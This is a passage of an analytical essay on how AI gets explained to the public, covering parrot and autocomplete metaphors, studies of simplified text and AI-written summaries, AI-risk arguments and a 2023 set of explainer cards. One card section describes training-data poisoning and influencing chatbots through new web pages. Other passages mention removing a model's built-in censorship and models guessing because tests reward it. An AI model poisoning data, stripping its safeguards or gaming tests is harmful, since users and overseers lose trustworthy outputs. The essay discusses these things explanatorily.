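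Lin's example for post-training is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. The official app refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the party line. Some of this censorship is in filters around the model and some is in the weights. Independent groups have retrained or edited the weights so that the model answers such questions, while largely preserving its other abilities. This case supports the "removable filter" belief more than Lin's label for it suggests, although removing the censorship took considerable effort.

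The last misconception covers both "digital mind" and its opposite, and the field's own vocabulary encourages the first. NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language* cites computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that many AI terms, such as "neural network" and "machine learning", compare the technology to a mind. Even "hallucination" does this, and Bender objects that the word implies a system that perceives things and is mostly right.

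Lin's paper presents an argument but no new data. He doesn't show that people who repeat a slogan make the mistake he pairs with it, and some surely don't. For example, an engineer can joke that a model is fancy autocomplete and still build a good search tool around it.

### Is "it predicts the next word" a good explanation?

The August 2025 survey counted next-word guessing as the right answer, but someone who thinks that answer is complete holds the first of Lin's misconceptions. The question also did not distinguish the model from the product, so people whose chatbots search the web had some reason to choose the database answer.

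Next-word prediction explains why a chatbot can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones and give different answers to the same question. It doesn't explain why the chatbot follows instructions, refuses some requests or recalls a customer's name from last week, because those behaviors depend on post-training and the rest of the deployed system.

The slogan "just autocomplete" describes a model's output and not the work needed to produce it, so it puts no clear limit on what the model can do. Chiang gives the example of compressing a file of a million sums. The most compact method would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could then do sums that were never in the file. Similarly, a system that predicts text well enough may have to work out some of what the text is about.

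Chiang doubted that this had happened. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right and apparently never learned to carry the one. That was fair evidence about GPT-3, but later systems are far more capable. Lin cites AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with a program that scores their proposals. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of 67 mathematical problems and beat it on several.

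Knowing what the model does is also little help in predicting how useful it will be to the people who use it. In a trial that Lin describes, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with ordinary resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case separately before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy reached 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary resources.

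An explainer can keep the next-word account and drop the "just". It could say, "A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, predicting what should come next. It may search the web first. Either way, it can be wrong." This leaves out post-training, but it corrects the belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database, without denying that they can search the web.

### What defenders of the parrot can reply

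Defenders of the slogan can answer that search changes the text going into a model without changing what the model does with it. In the lecture that The Student Life reported, Bender said that papier-mâché made of good data is still papier-mâché. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that search guarantees the truth, but a weaker one to Doreen, who wants to know whether search makes the VAT figure more likely to be right. On the FreshQA evidence, search does make it more likely.

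They can also object to some of Lin's examples. To show that AI can go beyond the average of what people have produced, he cites image and music generators and a program that plays Go, which he acknowledges is not a language model. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that lumping them together is part of the marketing. We can learn little about language models from what a Go program achieves.

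WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes Bender's response to Altman's joke that people are parrots too. She says that people do reuse other people's phrases, but they do so because the phrases are "meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate something.

The best argument for the slogans is probably that people need some protection against fluent text. Readers who underrate a chatbot may miss a useful answer, but those who take it for a wise friend may act on a false one. Slogans aren't the only protection, though. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build and use them to do, and they admit that the results can be clunky. Lin also wants people to describe what a system can do in functional terms, so the two sides agree on what to do instead. Their advice probably rules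 out "parrot" too, since the term compares software to an animal. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the term on the grounds that parrots mimic speech without understanding words as people do. By October 2026, Salvaggio, in *🎯🦜*, called the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy" and went back to the 2021 text to make sense of it.

The argument about accountability has held up better than the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. Bender and colleagues wrote in a footnote that people should ask whether a system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

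### Lin's own slogan

Lin proposes to escape the choice between parrot and mind by calling language models "simulators of discourse and task performance". But "simulator" plays down the competence that Lin wants people to notice, because it suggests that a model only imitates a task, as a flight simulator imitates flying. A chatbot that adds up a column of figures has really added them up, and an AI agent that books a train ticket has really booked it. The term also leaves out the model's search, memory and tools, which is the omission Lin criticises in "autocomplete". He counts the view of models as "powerful simulators devoid of understanding" among the deflationary ones. Presumably he objects only to "devoid of understanding", but readers who pick up the term "simulator" may well assume that part too.

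Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, applied the term to studies of people, where a model may stand in for a human participant. The term fitted that use better than it fits language models in general, and extending it this way is the kind of drift Lin complains about in other people's slogans.

He also claims more than his framework supports. He says these systems have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but then concludes that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency.

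### The comparisons people make for themselves

The debate about parrots and JPEGs seems to have had little effect on how Americans describe AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 people through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted the answers into 20 groups, the largest of which were tools (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%), followed by assistants and robots (8% each). Search engines and libraries together made up about 14%, so the idea that AI looks things up is common in this sample too. Neither parrots nor autocomplete formed a group. The closest group was the mirror, at 4%. One participant described AI as a computer predicting the next word with "no understanding".

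To measure anthropomorphism, the team had a language model compare the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns in each metaphor:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A metaphor counted as human-like if its score, A, was above zero. "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counted. The score reflects the words people chose, and someone who compares AI to a teacher doesn't necessarily think it is like a person. The team also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing its wording with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

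Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those of computers and search engines less common. "Stochastic parrot" became a word of the year during this period, even as the public was shifting toward more human-like metaphors.

People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less, though only 57 people made the thief comparison. Cheng and colleagues' statistical model explains 21% of the variation in trust. Demographics and frequency of use account for 12 percentage points, warmth, competence and human-likeness add 6, and the choice of metaphor adds only 3. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless call the metaphors and the perceptions behind them strong predictors of trust.

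Cheng and colleagues also warn that their data can't establish causation. Someone who already trusts a chatbot will naturally compare it to a wise friend. They still suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", and that designers should be careful with figurative language. This advice is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but only an experiment could show whether calling a chatbot a tool makes anyone trust it less.

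## What simplifying a text does to its readers

When readers can't follow an explainer, its writer usually makes it shorter and simpler. The best evidence on how this affects readers comes from plain-language summaries, which retell research papers for people outside the field. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes one with each of its reviews. Researchers have tested plain-language summaries far more often than explainers about AI.

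### How to measure plainness

The most common measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which surveyed research on automatic plain-language summaries since 2013, found it more popular than any other readability measure. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

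A 100-word passage with five sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9, which suits a reader of about 15. If an editor divides the same words into ten sentences, the 7.8 becomes 3.9 and the grade drops to 6.0, which suits a reader of about 12.

Shorter sentences are usually easier to read, but splitting a sentence can hide how its facts are connected. For example, "The model guesses because its tests reward guessing" could become "The model guesses. Its tests reward guessing." The reading grade level falls, but readers now have to infer that the second fact explains the first.

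The formula also doesn't measure what words mean. "The net has weights. They shift to cut loss." is a fair description of how a model learns, and its grade is −2.0, below any school grade. "A chatbot can make mistakes" has a higher grade, 2.9, but Doreen would understand only that one. Reversing the words in either example wouldn't change its grade.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google, 2025) notes that changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score poorly match people's ratings of clarity. The score is good for catching a 50-word sentence, but a writer who aims for a low score can get one without making the text clearer.

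### Jargon and interest

Jargon puts readers off even when the writer explains it. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment by Hillary Shulman and colleagues with 650 people. According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, participants read one paragraph each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bio-printing. Some got versions with technical terms and others got versions without them. The technical terms made the paragraphs harder to process, even when they were defined. Readers of the technical versions identified less with the science community, and reported less interest and understanding as a result.

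Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), a team that included Shulman, also tested 650 people, quite possibly the same ones. They found that jargon made readers resist persuasion more, see the technology as riskier and support its adoption less. A warning about AI full of technical terms might therefore alarm people without convincing them, although neither paper tested warnings about AI.

Jargon sometimes impresses people. *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) describes nine experiments in which Cruz and Lombrozo showed nearly 6,700 people scientific explanations, some complete and some circular, in plain language or jargon. "Chatbots state falsehoods because of their confabulatory tendencies" is circular because it means only that chatbots state falsehoods because they tend to. Most readers would notice the circularity if the sentence were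 written in plain words.

### The easiness effect

An easy-to-read text can make its readers too sure of themselves. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and other psychologists have studied this "easiness effect". *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which people without medical training read arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. One version of each text had many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less keen to consult an expert. They had no better grounds for this confidence, because judging the claim took the same expertise whichever version they read.

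*A new dimension of simplified science communication* lists several later studies that found each of these three effects. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, an online survey of 1,192 people, did not find the harmful effects. Its readers thought that authors who avoided jargon had more integrity and goodwill, and showed no sign of relying too much on their own judgement. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but nobody has established how common those conditions are.

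A reader who feels less need for an expert after reading a simplified text is not always mistaken. If a page from the tax office clearly states the VAT threshold, she is right not to pay an accountant to look it up. But if the page leaves out an exception that the accountant would have known about, she won't know to ask about it.

### Understanding and the feeling of it

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth", and found that it was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries.

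An explainer can easily produce this illusion. Doreen might feel she understands "it predicts what should come next" until someone asks her how that produces a letter about Mr Hughes's exhaust.

In a Google study, Guidroz and colleagues had the language model Gemini simplify 31 passages on subjects from medicine to law while trying to keep all the information. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified passages and answer multiple-choice questions. When people could still see the passage, they answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. Guessing would have scored 20%, so even with the simplified texts, most people either struggled or rushed to finish and get paid. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers and much smaller for everything else.

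Readers' confidence rose in more subjects than their accuracy did. Readers of simplified biology and literature texts felt surer of their answers, but the paper reports no clear gain in accuracy for either subject. Guidroz and colleagues concluded that researchers need to measure both confidence and accuracy.

The question with the largest gain, 38 percentage points, was about a lung disease. The simplified passage was no shorter than the original and kept several technical terms, but it explained them. It described emphysema, for instance, as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs". This suggests that definitions can help people answer questions even if, as Shulman's team found, they don't make jargon pleasant to read. The simplified passage also contains a mistake. It tells readers that the disease is becoming more common, but the original calls it "increasingly recognized",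 which may mean only that doctors diagnose it more often.

### When AI writes the summary

Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, ran an early test of AI-written summaries with GPT-4. He used papers from PNAS, an American science journal that publishes a "significance statement" for lay readers alongside the abstract. Across 34,584 papers, these statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts, by 0.31 standard deviations on an index of vocabulary, style and readability. Markowitz then gave 800 of the abstracts to GPT-4, along with the journal's guidance for authors. GPT-4's statements were simpler than the researchers' by 0.58 standard deviations, but still hard to read. They averaged 17.6 on Flesch Reading Ease, a related scale on which higher scores mean easier text and anything below about 30 counts as very difficult. The researchers' statements averaged 12.9.

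In a first experiment, 274 Americans judged the scientists behind GPT-4's statements to be more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In a second, with 250 people and a wider range of texts, only the difference in perceived intelligence was clear. People in the second experiment who read GPT-4's versions did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice comprehension question, but they wrote more accurate summaries in their own words. However, two OpenAI models graded those summaries and may have given higher scores to those that resembled GPT-4's phrasing. Markowitz also picked the pairs of texts that differed most in vocabulary, so typical pairs would probably show smaller effects.

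Later models have done well when people simply rate their summaries. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o summarise 18 Cochrane reviews. Thirteen assessors rated these summaries and the published human-written ones without knowing which were which. The median readability rating was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. The assessors would have submitted ChatGPT's version in 64% of cases and the human version in 36%. Two assessors were co-authors of the study, and the other eleven were laypeople recruited through personal networks and social media. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), science and engineering readers preferred an AI simplification for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements,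 but the simplifications sometimes replaced exact terms with vaguer ones.

Readers' ratings of a summary are poor evidence of how well they understood it. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between readers' ratings of a summary and their understanding of it.

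AI-written summaries had their best comprehension result in the ReLay study. Fifty people without medical training read expert-written summaries of three Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote them a tailored summary. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the chatbot, with 27 people doing better and 13 doing worse. But everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. People may also have learned more from the conversation than from the chatbot's summary.

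Personalising a summary can make its explanations less well supported by sources. In a separate test without readers, Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that models added against five extracts from medical papers. GPT-5.2's score for supported claims fell from 0.64 to 0.51 when it received a profile of the reader. Some of the unsupported claims were probably true, since five extracts can't cover everything, but a lay reader can't tell which.

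AI-written summaries are not always plainer than the text they summarize. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of papers with seven readability formulas, and every model's summaries scored as harder to read than both the researchers' own summaries and the original abstracts. Fitting a paper into a sentence or two leaves little room for short sentences. Llama 4, which tended to write longer summaries, produced the most readable ones of any model.

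How much simplicity helps depends on the reader. In one study in *Know Your Audience* (2024), among people who knew least about the subject, the simplest machine-written summaries scored much higher for understanding than the most complex ones. People in the top three of five levels of familiarity showed no significant difference. This is a reason to offer short and long versions, as some AI documentation does.

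### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary can be easy to read and free of invented facts but still claim too much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

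One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain treatments or none. It also reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

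Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion in the original. The numbers were mostly higher in the summaries, and asking for accuracy often made things worse:

| System | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the request that backfired to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation. They also suggest that human raters in post-training reward confident answers, much as they reward agreeable ones.

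Human experts generalized less broadly than the models. Summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles they covered, while the models' summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the digest's did. However, a university press office might not have met the digest's high standard.

The criteria are strict. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counted against ChatGPT, although most readers want to know about coffee in general rather than the people in one trial. By the same criteria, 54% of the 200 original abstracts in the wider sample had broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified,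 and they judged the summaries only by how closely they matched the originals. But a writer can't count on readers to supply a missing "some" or "in this trial". According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements differently.

All ten models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. Dropping qualifications is still tempting, for human writers too, because it shortens sentences and so improves the Flesch-Kincaid grade. It may also make a text more convincing. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* found that the better lay readers recognised findings as tentative, the less they trusted the text that reported them.

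### Ten arguments about AI risk, shortened

Shortening an argument can damage it in similar ways. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It gives each argument in a few numbered sentences and lists counterarguments below. Its "Powerful black boxes" argument has four steps. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works. Developers instead make AI by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors", so they don't understand the mechanisms inside. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences. If the systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

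The user jemist criticised these summaries on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*. ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades.) Jemist thought most people would react to the second step with "I understand all those words individually, but not together". Grace and Young had shortened the wording without adapting the ideas for newcomers. Jemist's own version, which is 51 words long instead of 37, explains that a computer learns to produce certain outputs without anyone telling it how, and that people often have no idea why an AI behaves as it does.

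Jemist also tried a version by Claude, in which developers keep adjusting random systems "until they do what we want". One commenter preferred this because ordinary readers may not know the word "output". Claude's wording is easier to read, but it weakens the argument, because readers may wonder what there is to worry about if the systems already do what we want. "In the direction of desired behaviors" is clumsier but leaves room for systems that fall short. Jemist's third step drops a comparison. Grace and Young claimed only that poorly understood systems are more likely to go wrong than well-understood ones, while jemist wrote that an AI "could easily" behave in unwanted ways.

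A simplified text can also fail by keeping the wrong details. A friend of jemist's made a poster for the campaign group Pause AI to explain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks. The poster showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing it, and an AGI inventing a chess AI to use as a tool. Jemist's partner thought this meant that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs.

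The third failure is to compress a text until it no longer sounds human. Jemist's example, from the argument that AI could dominate people as people dominate other animals, begins "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice". Jemist proposed saying that chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos, and then asking whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One reader found the original question, whether orangutans should have invented humans, more direct, because people may now be inventing something more powerful than themselves. Another objected to the argument itself, because they thought the evolution of apes was no evidence about AI at all.

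Jemist had not tested any of the rewrites, but pointed out that the black-box argument had done worse than average in a survey. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes that survey, in which about 570 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, and answered again. The result is weak evidence that the argument was badly written, because respondents said whether they understood it but were not tested, and a clear argument can fail to persuade because it is weak. Grace and Young had themselves considered this argument, "Powerful black boxes", one of their worst.

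Leaving out the counterarguments made more difference. In the first round, which included them, 21 people lowered their probability and 7 raised it. In the main round of 500, which didn't, 15% lowered it and 20% raised it. A writer who cuts the objections to save space may unintentionally turn a neutral summary into advocacy. People's ratings were again unreliable. Grace and Young included a dummy argument that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and it came third when people rated how compelling each argument was as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

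Jemist suggests imagining how a reader would summarise the argument. Asking a real reader would be better, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their understanding only when they had to explain something. This is hard to do on a large scale. When Guidroz and colleagues tried written answers in a pilot study, many were too short to use. It is easier with one patient friend, if that friend resembles the intended readers. A drama teacher who commented on jemist's post guessed that only about 10 of the 100 people he regularly dealt with would understand even the improved versions in 20 seconds.

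## Fifteen cards on generative AI from 2023

*Generative AI: What You Need To Know* is a free website of fifteen information cards, each a short explainer on one topic, meant to be scanned and read on its own. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, launched the site in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. He tried out the explainer on his parents and quizzed them afterwards. The cards are clear and cover many topics, and they are old enough to show how an explainer about AI ages.

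### How the cards are built

A typical card makes six claims, each with a short bold heading and two or three sentences of explanation. One heading on the *Hallucinations* card, for example, is "Larger AI models hallucinate more". The explanation, which ends with "Bigger is worse", attributes this claim to all research so far, in all problem domains.

Each card also has its own page with a list of references. The *Hallucinations* card has 28 in alphabetical order, including the "stochastic parrots" paper. The page doesn't show which references support which claims, so a reader who doubts the claim that bigger is worse has to search the whole list for the evidence. The page that gathers all fifteen cards has only a few suggestions for further reading.

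Two of the cards are an introduction and a glossary. The other thirteen cover language models, image generation, artificial general intelligence, the AI industry's record of false promises, shortcut "reasoning", bias and safety, fraud and abuse, privacy, hallucinations, copyright, plagiarism, the poisoning of training data, and code generation.

Bjarnason first made the cards to go with his book *The Intelligence Illusion*. In *Additions to my book, The Intelligence Illusion*, he offered them as PDFs, free with the $35 ebook or $9.99 on their own. When he later launched the website, he wrote that he had got tired of watching pundits make false claims about AI and had turned the cards into a site in a couple of days. The site still promotes the book. Each card points to the relevant chapters, and the home page includes readers' praise for the book.

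### What the cards are for

The stated aim of the cards is to help readers develop an "AI-bullshit detector". To show why they need one, Bjarnason lists several AI failures. IBM spent billions on its Watson project and then sold it for far less. The Dutch tax authority used a faulty system to look for benefit fraud and pushed thousands of people into poverty. American hospitals invested millions in sepsis-detection software that didn't work. These failures are good reasons to distrust people who sell AI, but they are weak evidence about chatbots, which work differently and are used for other tasks.

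The cards are open advocacy, but they give language models some credit. The introduction calls the models "a useful innovation" before calling them "very flawed", and another card recommends them for turning a casual email into a formal letter, which is close to what Doreen uses hers for. The risks still take up far more space than the benefits. Four days after announcing the site's new domain, Bjarnason wrote that the best case he could see was "a massive acceleration of Silicon Valley's worst instincts".

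On the book's sales page, Bjarnason says that he quizzed his parents to make sure the text was fairly free of jargon. Many writers don't test their explainers on anyone, and even two readers can catch an undefined term. But he doesn't report the questions or the scores, and a quiz on what the cards contain can't show whether they are right. Parents who answered that bigger models hallucinate more would have passed. The phrase "Bigger is worse" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.3, but that score measures how easy it is to read, not whether it is accurate.

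### A revised book and unrevised cards

Bjarnason seems not to have revised or withdrawn the cards. Copies of the home page from September 2025 and the glossary card from November 2025 have the original wording. His list of posts about AI, which runs to October 2025, includes no announcement of a new version. The cards still advertise the first edition of the book, and the one on shortcut reasoning refers readers to chapter 17 for a subject that is now in chapter 18.

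When he announced the second edition of *The Intelligence Illusion* in November 2024, he described two mistakes in the first. He had been too optimistic, suggesting how the industry might reduce some of the risks, and managers concluded that it would. He had also assumed that anyone who read a detailed list of flaws would decide against using the technology, but consultants and managers used his list to learn which risks to play down. For the second edition, he removed every mention of a possible future fix and changed the subtitle from "a practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI" to "Why generative models are bad for business".

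So the book became more sceptical while models were getting better at some of the things that the cards call impossible.

### Claims that held up

On the "Fraud & Abuse" card, Bjarnason warned that AI output was flooding every venue that pays for text, images or audio, and that people often combined it with fake clicks or streams to collect royalties. The warning was right at least for music. In October 2026 the music streaming service Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

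The "Privacy" card has the advice that Doreen needs most: "Do not enter private or confidential data into hosted AI software." The advice still holds because it depends much more on who can see the chats than on how capable the model is. The card also describes pasting confidential data into ChatGPT as "effectively leaking it", which overstates the risk for some products but errs on the side of caution.

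The claim that attackers can poison training data has held up in part. To poison a model, an attacker publishes documents designed to change its behaviour, for example to make it write more favourably about a particular keyword. According to the card, this often takes only a hundred or so documents, and in one study it cost as little as $60. The general danger remains, because models still learn from whatever text gets through the developers' cleaning. However, the card's account of the defence is out of date. Bjarnason thought OpenAI was relying on old data for protection, since its training text ended in 2021. Chatbots can now search the web while they answer, so an attacker may be able to influence a reply through a new page, without touching the training data.

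### Claims that later evidence overturned

On the card *Shortcut "Reasoning"*, Bjarnason argued that AI models solve problems only by finding patterns in existing data and therefore "will not be able to handle genuinely new problems or circumstances". He had some evidence for this in 2023. Models often failed when someone reworded a question, and critics suspected that GPT-4 did well in exams partly because its training text included the questions. His most vivid example was a program that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays but had learned to tell whether the patient was lying down. That program was not a language model, so it is weak evidence of what language models can do.

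A mathematical result from 2026 contradicts the prediction. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture among the big open problems in optimization. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it before.

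Someone who agrees with the card could reply that the model only recombined known techniques. That may be true, as it may be of many human mathematicians. If so, the card's account of how models reason would hold, but its prediction about what they can't do would still be wrong, and a business that reads the card needs the prediction to be right.

The claim that larger models hallucinate more was too broad even in 2023. Its most likely source is a paper on the card's reference list. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The researchers tried many of the questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered truthfully, but the largest, which had learned the superstition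 better, said that you would have seven years of bad luck. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

But Lin and colleagues also asked questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions, and the larger models did better on those. They expected larger models to make fewer errors of other kinds too, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The phrase "in all problem domains" therefore already contradicted one of the card's references when Bjarnason published the card.

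The opposite claim, that bigger models hallucinate less, is no more reliable. *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, by the usability writer Jakob Nielsen, has the heading "Bigger AI Models Hallucinate Less" and cites a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 invented 40% of its literature references and ChatGPT 4 invented 29%. But the two systems may differ in much more than size, so size may not explain the improvement.

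Recent tests point to something other than size. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer without web search, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined to answer. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

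Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5.5 scored 48 overall, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Together with its 50% rate, this implies that it answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, so a 50% rate doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Opus 5.5, but Carbon would be safer for someone who can't.

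Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so these results can't test the card's claim directly. But they show that highly capable models can have very different hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues had already found that a model's general intelligence did not reliably predict how much it hallucinated. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because developers tune them for tests that reward guessing.

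### Claims still in dispute

The "Hallucinations" card also says that all AI text is fabricated, and the "Language Models" card goes further by describing all of a model's output as hallucination that occasionally has factual elements. Bjarnason's point that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way is reasonable, and others still make it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, argues that they will persist as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, calls chatbots "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

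The cards use "hallucination" in two conflicting senses. If all output is hallucination, larger models can't hallucinate more than smaller ones. "Occasionally" is also a strange way to describe a model that answers 58% of very hard questions correctly from memory.

The card on artificial general intelligence calls the intelligence of chatbots an illusion that "falls apart under scientific scrutiny" and says a bumblebee has more general-purpose smarts than ChatGPT, "because the AI has none". The card doesn't say what it means by intelligence. If it means solving hard problems that nobody has solved before, AI's mathematical results in 2026 refute the claim. If intelligence includes good sense, the claim is more defensible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom", because it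 solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. If intelligence requires understanding or experience, test scores won't settle the question. The card's warning about anthropomorphism is sound under any of these definitions.

The last disputed claim is that AI detectors don't work. Bjarnason wrote that no existing software reliably identified AI output and that most checkers regularly mistook human work for AI. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so it must have some way to recognise them. But its figures can't include the tracks it fails to recognise, and success with music is weak evidence that detectors work on text.

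Whether a detector works also depends on how people use its results. If a text checker wrongly flags 1% of human writing, a school that ran 2,000 honest essays through it would accuse about 20 innocent students. A streaming service might accept the same error rate when choosing which songs to recommend, so "don't work" can be good advice for the school but wrong for the streaming service.

### What the card form leaves out

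The text of the cards gives no date. An attentive reader could guess the date from the mentions of GPT-4 or the newest references, but "Larger AI models hallucinate more" sounds like a lasting fact about AI. The evidence for it concerned models from 2021 and earlier, which few people use today.

Qualifiers get lost too. According to the full sentence on the *Hallucinations* card, hallucinations "tend to" increase with size. The heading and the phrase "Bigger is worse" both leave out "tend to". Someone who scans the card, as its design encourages, will remember one of these stronger versions. Bjarnason wrote the card without a language model, but Peters and Chin-Yee found the same problem in AI-written summaries of research.

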